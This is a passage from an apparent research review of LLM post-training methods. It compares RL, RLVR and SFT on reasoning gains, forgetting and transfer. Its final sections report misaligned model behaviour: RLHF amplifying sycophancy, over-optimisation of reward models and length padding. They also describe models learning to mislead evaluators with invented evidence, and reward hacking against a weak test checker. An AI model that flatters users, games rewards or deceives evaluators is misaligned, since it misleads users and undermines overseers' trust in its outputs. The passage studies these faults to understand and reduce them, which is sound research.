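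A second experiment tested whether RL could transfer these skills to a new kind of story. RL failed to do so when the new setting made up at most 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text. When two-operation problems in that setting made up 1 per cent of the text, RL could train the model to solve problems with 20 operations. The model needed to have seen the basic steps in that setting, but not their combinations.

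The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results for SFT. Models that had learned individual skills before RL could combine them in new ways afterwards, while models that had learned from complete solutions generalised poorly. After RL, the remaining errors were more often in the individual skills than in combining them.

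These experiments largely reconcile the findings of Yue and colleagues with those of *ProRL*. Pretraining covers contest mathematics heavily, so RLVR can add less there than on unfamiliar puzzles. The results may not extend to difficult proofs, however, because the harder arithmetic problems were just longer versions of the easy ones, and a difficult proof may need an idea that no easier problem contains.

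#### Chess, and a law for returns on RL compute

Chess gives researchers similar control, but its difficulty is less uniform. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and trained them with GRPO on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

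On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. This would explain why pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models. Raising such unlikely moves may be a less striking change than it sounds, because a move with a probability of 3 per cent already appears at least once in 39 per cent of sets of 16 attempts. The models also learned to consider more alternatives, but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with sequences longer than five moves.

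The 36 combinations of pretraining and RL also showed how much a model gains from RL compute. Earlier work by Khatri and colleagues had modelled the score as an S-shaped curve that rises with RL compute and flattens at a ceiling. Few of the chess runs got near the flat part, so Shen and colleagues used a straight-line approximation:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

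Here *R* is pass@1, *L* is the loss at the end of pretraining, *N* is the number of weights, and *T* is the number of pretraining tokens. *C* is the compute spent on RL, and *C*_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function *f* gives pass@1 at *C*_ref, and *g* gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If *g* were 0.05, ten times the compute would add 5 percentage points and a hundred times would add 10.

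Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those trained on more pretraining tokens had a larger *g*. The best share of compute for RL therefore grew with the budget, from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million weights to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. For pass@16, using extra compute for pretraining often helped more than using it for RL. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematics followed the same pattern as the chess models. Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so the straight-line formula applies only before the gains level off.

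A model that scores higher after RL doesn't always write better reasoning. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a 7-billion-weight language model to play chess. SFT on the best moves alone led to the strongest play after RL, but the model's reasoning no longer matched the moves it chose. SFT on sequences of several moves led to comparable play, with reasoning that matched the moves.

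### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, researchers found that some Qwen models improved even when the reward had nothing to do with the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that rewarding wrong answers also helped this model. Llama models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

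Random rewards should have no effect on average, because every response is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage. One explanation for why they can still have one is that PPO-style clipping upsets this balance. With ε at 0.2, clipping stops pushing up the probability of a token that starts at 0.02 once it reaches 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never stops it from rising. This would strengthen the model's existing tendencies, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well for Qwen. Other researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and point to the strength of the starting model instead.

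Another explanation is that models had memorised the test problems. When researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined activity inside the models and concluded that training with spurious rewards had activated memorised answers. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, but Llama and OLMo did not.

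Prompt formatting also affects how large the gain from RL appears. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen base models scored much lower with the official chat format than without it, and much of the apparent gain from RL only made up that difference.

But memorised problems can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. When the prompt also included instructions to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training must have made an existing ability easier to use.

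These results weaken many earlier claims about RLVR, because researchers often tested new methods on Qwen models and MATH-500. In the original experiment, only about 8 of the 29 points gained depended on the rewards being correct. Memorisation also affects the pass@*k* dispute, because a base model that has seen a problem may recall its answer in one of 256 attempts and so appear to be capable of the reasoning already. The most informative tests use problems published after the model's pretraining, a second family of models, and a comparison run with random rewards.

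### What counts as new?

A base model gives every possible response some probability, because softmax never assigns a token zero. A solution therefore counts as new if the base model would not produce it in any practical number of attempts. Researchers then need to separate three kinds of change: producing the base model's existing solutions more reliably, combining its existing steps in new ways, and producing steps that are themselves new.

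Greater reliability is by far the best-supported effect of RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picked out 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before a short run of RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts at each. The paper also found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 published models, including a later version of the *ProRL* model, with their starting points. The trained models finished more of their responses within the length limit and were right more often, but they seldom solved problems that had been beyond the starting models.

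Results for larger models and longer tasks suggest something similar. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes RL on an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights. On a test of office tasks, the model's pass rate rose from 14.8 to 27.5 per cent. The share of tasks in which it never opened the inbox or the messaging app fell from 74.3 to 41.2 per cent. The model presumably already knew how to open an inbox, but learned to look for information before acting.

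Making a model more reliable at individual steps can let it combine them in new ways. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and a base model gets each one right 1 per cent of the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so even with 1,024 attempts its chance of success (pass@1,024) would be only 0.1 per cent. If RL on easier problems raises each step to 50 per cent, the model solves the whole problem one time in eight. Only the combination of steps is new, but the model can now solve in a few attempts a problem it almost never solved before. The controlled arithmetic experiments show gains of this kind.

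There is much less evidence that RLVR can teach a model an entirely new step. In the arithmetic experiments, RL failed when pretraining had left out the basic steps in a new setting. *ProRL*'s successes are the best candidates, but they could also be new combinations of existing steps, which we can't rule out without a record of everything its starting model was trained on. Demonstrations from a teacher model can supply steps that the model would never have tried, which is probably why the distilled model still outperformed its base model at large *k*.

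## Which method keeps old abilities, and which gains carry over to new tasks?

A model uses the same weights for every task, so training it on one can change how well it does the others. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities *catastrophic forgetting*, and improvement on tasks the model wasn't trained on *transfer*, or generalisation. Several influential papers from 2025 concluded that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting and more transfer than SFT. Work from 2026 has weakened both conclusions, mainly by giving SFT better settings and more data.

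### Forgetting at equal gains

A model that learns little of a new task may also forget little, so a fair comparison has to account for how much each model learned. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using the same prompts for SFT and for GRPO without a KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones. They trained dozens of models with different settings, scored each on the new task and on six unrelated tests, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new-task and unrelated-test scores.

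As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on old tasks barely moved with GRPO but fell with SFT. The drop was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with sharp losses. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT on larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, reaching high accuracy still lowered the old scores a lot.

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tests by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on the other tests.

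### Distance from the starting model

The best predictor of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found across training methods was the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured only on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among their language models (R² = 0.71). A developer could therefore get some warning of forgetting without testing any old abilities.

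The same relationship was much tighter, with an R² of 0.96, in a small image classifier. The network first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, such as 0, 2 or 8 for a picture of a 4, so the task had many correct policies, as open-ended writing does. One SFT run labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used two labels for each parity. The two runs lost different amounts of accuracy on clothing, but the results from both runs and from RL fell on a single curve when plotted against KL divergence.

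Changes in the weights or in the network's internal activity predicted forgetting less well, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58. Update sparsity did not explain RL's advantage, because training in 32-bit precision removed the sparsity without changing performance.

#### The oracle experiment

Shenfeld and colleagues changed KL divergence directly, because a correlation can't show that it matters in its own right. The three-answer toy model shows how the choice of demonstrations changes it. The starting probabilities are 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C, and only B is wrong. SFT on C alone leads to a policy that always answers C, with a KL divergence of 2.30 from the starting policy. SFT on A alone leads to one that always answers A, with a divergence of 1.61. SFT on two As for every C removes B but keeps the original ratio of A to C, which gives a divergence of 1.20, the smallest possible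 for a policy that is always right.

Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the equivalent labels for every digit image and used them for SFT. The resulting model forgot less than the RL model, so SFT can preserve old abilities better than RL if its examples come from the right distribution. On this account, RL has the advantage of tending towards such a distribution without anyone having to calculate it. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions that real networks don't fully meet, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy closest to its starting point.

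The oracle requires the starting probability of every correct answer, which nobody can list for a long chain of thought, so the strongest causal evidence for the KL account comes from a digit classifier. The evidence from language models is less consistent. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, or about 27 per cent of the variation. That figure isn't directly comparable with 71 per cent, because it comes from a straight-line fit to data pooled from several models and tasks.

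Even within one task, though, more divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a small Llama model on MMLU with a larger model's answers, and another copy with its own answers. The copy trained on the larger model's answers had a higher KL divergence, 48 against 39, but lost less on other tests, 28.9 points against 34.6. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes an RL model that kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model did, despite a larger KL divergence. KL divergence seems useful as a warning sign, but it can't be the whole cause of forgetting.

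### On-policy data or wrong answers?

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could affect forgetting. It trains on the current model's own responses, and it makes the wrong ones less likely. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai and colleagues, 2025) attributes reduced forgetting to learning from wrong answers. Chen and colleagues say it attributes the effect to a particular way of computing the advantage. The two descriptions are related, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which gives wrong answers a negative coefficient.

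Shenfeld and colleagues tested both differences on the chemistry questions, using four training methods:

| Source of responses | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Other models | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce samples responses from the current model and trains on the correct ones with a coefficient of 1. SimPO, which is similar to DPO, learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers. Only the source of the responses, whether the current model or a fixed set, made much difference.

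Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage. Their results do not fully rule out the other explanation. When the larger Llama model was trained on instruction following, REINFORCE and GRPO improved it by similar amounts, 17.8 and 18.4 points, but its scores on other tests fell 7.7 points with REINFORCE and only 3.4 with GRPO. In most of the other comparisons REINFORCE learned less, so its small losses are not surprising. On Countdown, it gained 7.5 points and GRPO gained 60.4. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following.

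#### How fresh the responses have to be

Chen and colleagues also varied how recently the model had written its training data. In *Self-SFT*, the starting model wrote all the responses once, and SFT on the correct ones caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT. Sampling once per pass takes less compute than sampling at every step.

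The failure of Self-SFT is a problem for the KL account. Self-SFT trains on only the starting model's correct responses, which follow exactly the distribution that the oracle aims for, the correct policy closest to the start. Yet on MMLU the small Llama model ended at a KL divergence of 39 after Self-SFT, compared with 4 after GRPO. Training evidently took steps that were too large and overshot its target, perhaps by memorising the particular responses in the sample.

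#### Tokens the model was sure about

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a more detailed reason why other models' text does damage. Such text contains many tokens to which the student gives a very low probability while giving a different token a high one. Suppose the student gives one token a probability of 0.98 and the demonstration's token 0.01. SFT then raises the logit of the demonstration's token by 0.99 and lowers the other token's by 0.98. If the student had instead spread its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the logit of the demonstration's token would rise by the same amount, but every other logit would fall by at most 0.01.

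A model rarely samples tokens it considers very unlikely, so on-policy data contain few of these conflicts. In a pilot study, SFT that skipped tokens in the lowest 15 per cent for both probability and entropy showed almost no catastrophic forgetting. Some of SFT's forgetting therefore comes from a small part of its data, which a developer can exclude without using reinforcement learning.

Mixing old data into the training set also helps preserve old abilities. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models a policy as two peaks of probability, one for old abilities and one for the new task. In this model, SFT on new data alone removes the probability from the old peak. If a tenth of the training data are old, the optimum keeps a tenth of the probability there. RL, in the corresponding model, changes the old peak only where the two peaks overlap. However, in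 Chen and colleagues' simulations of a similar model, RL also caused forgetting once the new task was far enough from anything the policy already did.

### The learning rate

The distillation experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, in which the learning rate governed forgetting, left open whether GRPO's advantage over SFT would disappear in the same way. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested this by repeating four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons and then changing only SFT's learning rate and batch size. Each cell gives the change in points on the new task, followed by the average change on five other tests:

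| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Retuning SFT removed most of the forgetting in every case. The larger model then kept its old abilities as well with SFT as with GRPO, though the smaller one still kept them better with GRPO. Joshi and colleagues did not retune GRPO, so it might do better than the table shows.

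The original SFT runs used learning rates 10 to 20 times as high as GRPO's. The retuned runs used a fifth or a tenth of the original SFT rate and a batch size of 16 or 32 instead of 128. Two passes through 12,000 MMLU examples take about 190 steps with a batch size of 128 and 1,500 with a batch size of 16, so retuning made the updates smaller and more numerous. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower rate and found that SFT no longer reached the same accuracy, even with more passes. That test used self-generated data and apparently kept the original batch size.

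The learning rate Chen and colleagues used for their larger models is uncertain. Their paper gives 0.000005, but Joshi and colleagues took 0.00005 from the released training script. The script's rate fits the 27.8-point loss on old tests that Chen and colleagues reported better, because when Joshi and colleagues ran SFT at the lower rate, scores on old tests fell by only 1.6 points.

The same trade-off appears in training on long reasoning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports SFT at two learning rates. At 0.00002, the model scored 22.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME, and its instruction-following score fell from 73.9 to 54.4. At 0.000005, it scored 21.3 per cent on the AIME and 68.9 on instruction following. The model trained at the higher rate solved an average of about a quarter of a problem more on the AIME but scored 14.5 points lower on instruction following.

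#### Can the explanations be reconciled?

Much of the disagreement disappears if the learning rate largely determines how much a model changes, while the source of the data affects how much damage that change does. KL divergence could then measure the change, but nobody has confirmed this in the retuned runs. Joshi and colleagues tracked the size of the weight changes and the training loss, neither of which predicted catastrophic forgetting, but they do not report KL divergence.

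On-policy data still give some protection against forgetting. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with *self-distillation fine-tuning* (SDFT). In SDFT, the model writes a response, and a slowly updated copy of the model that can see the demonstration supplies the target probabilities. They chose each method's settings by the sum of its gain on the new task and its change on nine old abilities. On chemistry and tool use, SFT did about as well as SDFT. On questions from the American bar exam, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but it too forgot badly when the rate was high enough.

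SFT looks worst when researchers choose its settings based only on the new task. In the chemistry experiment, doing so raised SFT's performance on the new task by another 2.2 points and lowered it on old tasks by another 7.1.

The learning rate does not fully explain Shenfeld and colleagues' results. They tried overlapping ranges, from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for GRPO. Some of their SFT runs also used small batches. Joshi and colleagues used the same chemistry data and found an SFT setting that gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4. But their model had 7 billion weights rather than 3 billion, and they did not train on mathematics, where Shenfeld and colleagues found the widest gap.

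The retuned SFT runs contradict the claim that a model must learn from its own responses to avoid forgetting. The claim about wrong answers has the least support, since two experiments removed them and kept most of the benefit. RLVR can also cause forgetting, as R1-Zero's weaker instruction following shows.

### What has the model lost?

A model can score lower on a test without losing the knowledge it needs. At the highest learning rate, Joshi and colleagues' models lost 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written response, such as code or mathematics, but only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. The models may have kept much of the knowledge but failed to write usable answers.

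The training examples can directly cause a model to lose old abilities. Chen and colleagues' SFT data for Countdown contained no reasoning, which is why Joshi and colleagues left that task out. After SFT on this data, the larger Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6 per cent to zero. After GRPO on the same puzzles, it was 42.0 per cent.

Average scores can also hide forgetting. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before training and 65 afterwards, it may have learned 15 answers and lost 10. Harmon et al. (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the questions that models got right before training and wrong afterwards. Across nearly 30 pairs of models, they found low to moderate forgetting when developers had applied SFT or RL to a base model, along with moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. When the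 starting model already followed instructions, small training sets caused little forgetting and larger ones gave mixed results. The experiments above, which trained an instruction-tuned model on one narrow task, may therefore overstate how much forgetting an ordinary pipeline causes.

The order of stages matters too. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT after RL substantially degrades a model, and suggests that SFT's larger weight changes overwrite what RL taught. It adds that RL might overwrite what SFT taught if RL made the larger changes.

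### Do gains survive a change of rules?

The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) became the slogan of the debate about transfer. One of the paper's tasks is GeneralPoints, a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt explained the rule. A king, an 8, a 2 and an ace add up to 24 under the test rule but only 21 under the training rule, so a model that has memorised "king means 10" will miss this easy solution.

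The other task, V-IRL, is navigation through real city streets. The model trained with compass directions, but the test instructions used left and right.

Chu and colleagues first gave the model a short round of SFT so that it produced answers in the right format, and then continued with either method. These are its scores under the changed rules, in the text-only versions of the tasks:

| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
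|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| V-IRL navigation | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

SFT's performance collapsed in navigation, but RL's gain in the card game was only 3.5 points. SFT's losses may also have a simple cause. If the rule in the prompt never changes during training, a model can reproduce every demonstration without using the rule.

Later studies changed the SFT data to remove that shortcut. In their survey of reasoning SFT, Yu and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts systematically so that the model stopped depending on the prompts' wording. Yu and colleagues also cite several studies in which models trained on answers without chains of thought generalised poorly. Unlike a bare answer, a chain of thought that states what a king is worth gives the model a step it can change when the rule changes.

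Stopping SFT too early can also make it look as if it doesn't generalise. Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, report that scores outside the training subject first fell during SFT on long chains of thought, then recovered and rose above their starting level. Longer training isn't always safe, though, since it can increase forgetting when the learning rate is high.

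### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The RL version improved in other areas, while SFT versions often lost general abilities.

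Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, followed this design with Qwen2.5-7B and gave SFT more data. RL on mathematics problems raised the model's average on twelve tests in other areas from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but fell short elsewhere. Three of the tests show how uneven the results were:

| Training on mathematics | MATH-500 | Action planning | MMLU-Pro |
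|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 23.3 | 9.2 |
| RL | 74.8 | 50.1 | 45.7 |
| SFT, solutions from the RL model | 74.8 | 58.0 | 19.4 |
| SFT, solutions from Qwen3-14B | 75.0 | 45.3 | 1.1 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, so random guessing should score about 10 per cent. A score of 1.1 probably means the model seldom gave its answer in a form that could be scored. The base model's 9.2 suggests a similar problem. Much of RL's apparent transfer to this test may therefore come from learning to finish with an answer that can be scored, rather than from better reasoning about law or biology.

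Hou and colleagues then pointed out that the comparison had favoured RL, which trained on eight responses to each problem while SFT trained on one. When they gave SFT as many correct responses as RL had produced, about 39,000, its average outside mathematics came close to RL's. When they also added about 98,000 wrong responses to equal RL's total, SFT matched RL. SFT on the best mixture, with 90 per cent of responses from the RL-trained model and 10 per cent from Qwen3-14B, did better than RL. Hou and colleagues attribute the gain from more data to rarer solution methods, which small datasets tend to miss.

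However, most of that data came from a model already trained with RL. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on transferable reasoning once RL has produced it, much as DeepSeek did in the third stage of R1. It is weaker evidence that SFT could replace RL from the start.

The match between teacher and student also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used solutions from Qwen3-32B to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model. The Gemma model lost ability on a much broader range of tests than the Qwen model did. The Qwen model also outscored the RL models on GPQA Diamond, a test outside its training data.

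### Evidence on RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023), the main study of generalisation under RLHF, predates reasoning models. It compared SFT with RLHF on summarising and following instructions. RLHF generalised better to new kinds of input, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data. It also made responses much less varied. The tests measured the quality of responses, so they don't show whether RLHF would help a model carry mathematical reasoning into another subject.

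Training a model on its own responses does not always prevent forgetting. InstructGPT was trained this way with RLHF and still got worse at some earlier tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. The reward may explain why RLVR differs. A program that checks answers accepts any response that reaches the right one, so the model can keep most of its habits. A preference model scores the whole response, including its tone, length and layout, so the model may have to change some of those habits to get the highest score.

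There is even less evidence about preference tuning on fixed pairs. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT in Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, but its pairs contrasted right and wrong answers instead of human preferences. Joshi and colleagues list DPO among the methods that still need to be compared using settings chosen for both learning and retention. No one appears to have published such a comparison for RLHF.

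## What new faults does each method introduce?

Post-training can also give a model new faults. These tend to appear where a demonstration, a predicted preference or a passed check differs from a correct and honest answer.

### Copied errors and copied confidence

The SFT loss makes every token of a demonstration more likely, so a student model learns its teacher's mistakes and mannerisms along with its reasoning. Piskorz and colleagues' student models similarly picked up their teacher's Spanish.

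Confidence is riskier to copy because it should depend on what the student knows. Suppose a teacher knows the answers to 90 of 100 factual questions and answers "I don't know" to the other 10. A student that knows only 50 answers but copies the teacher's confidence will give about 90 definite answers, and about 40 of them will be guesses. The loss can't correct this because it compares the student's text with the teacher's and doesn't measure what the student knows.

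A developer could first test which questions the student can answer, then rewrite the demonstrations for the questions it can't answer as admissions of ignorance. The formula gives a reason to expect the fault but doesn't show how large it is. The best evidence on its size comes from comparisons of finished models.

### Sycophancy can grow from a small bias

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined Anthropic's published preference data for its source. The researchers described each pair of responses by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs. But a reward model trained on such choices also scored truthful responses higher.

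The bias may be smaller than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in three collections of preference data were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

A small bias can have a large effect once a policy optimises for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that under light training RLHF increases agreement with false claims if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 40 per cent of its responses, and labellers prefer the agreeing response in 55 per cent of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference gives a reward gap of 0.2. At the RLHF optimum, agreement rises to 45 per cent if β, the weight on the KL penalty,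 is 1, and to 83 per cent if β is 0.1.

The same reward raises agreement less when the model is already confident of the facts. If it had agreed 1 per cent of the time before training, agreement would rise to only 7 per cent with β at 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the gap predicted which way the model's behaviour would move. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to keep sycophancy at its starting level. In the example, the penalty would be 0.2. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting agreement with false claims, and it doesn't remove any sycophancy the model had before RLHF.

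### Optimising a reward model too far

Sycophancy is one case of a more general problem called *over-optimisation*. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy can keep raising its score after its responses have stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in the InstructGPT setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion weights stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against them, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the smaller model's score continued to climb. For reinforcement learning, the gold score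 *R* fitted

$$R=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.4, the formula gives these values:

| KL divergence from the start | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 80 | 1.11 |
| 150 | −0.03 |

The gain peaks where log *d* equals *a*/*b* − 1, at a KL divergence of about 20 in this example. For any values of the constants, the gain falls back to zero when the divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

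Noise in the reward model explains only part of this. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in true quality. True quality would then rise half as fast as the score, but it would never fall. Something else must cause the fall, such as the policy starting to produce kinds of text on which the reward model is systematically wrong.

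Larger reward models and more preference data both raised the gold score a policy could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely did better than chance. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping earlier, since it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of R1's training, which was a form of early stopping.

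#### Padded answers

Preference tuning without a reward model has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements are used as the measure of true quality. Length was one of the easiest features to exploit. Smaller models and models that had to stay close to their starting point relied on it more.

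Correcting the training objective for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, although it did change the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model. Presumably the policy can exploit other features once length no longer helps.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Over-optimisation is most dangerous when human evaluators can't detect it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

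RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table gives percentages before and after training, and its last column covers only items that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
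| Questions, general reward model | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. Its arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent after RLHF.

However, the experiment has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the stories. A policy trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

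Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the setting with the task-specific reward model.

The original results therefore probably exaggerate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are better evidence about tasks where neither the policy nor the judge has enough information to know what is correct. The rerun also suggests a remedy, which is to give both the full source material.

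### A checker that accepts the wrong program

In the terms used here, the programming half of that experiment was RLVR with a weak checker. It used no human preferences in training. Problems had about 34 tests on average, but a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest.

Suppose such a checker tests programs meant to sort a list of numbers, using only the lists [2, 1] and [3, 2, 1]. It wrongly passes a program that only reverses its input. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the policy's programs sort correctly, 30 per cent reverse the list, and 60 per cent do neither.

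The average reward is 0.4, and GRPO gives the sorting and reversing programs the same advantage of +1.22. At the exact optimum with a weak KL penalty, only programs that pass remain, and there are still three reversing programs for every sorting program. The average reward has risen from 0.4 to 1, but only 25 per cent of the programs are correct. Real training could do worse, because the reversing program is more common and so gains probability faster.

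Adding a third test, the list 1, 3, 2, fixes the problem because the reversing program returns 2, 3, 1 and fails. Sorting then gets an advantage of +3 and everything else −0.33. A stronger KL penalty would not have helped, because it can't distinguish between two programs that earn the same reward.

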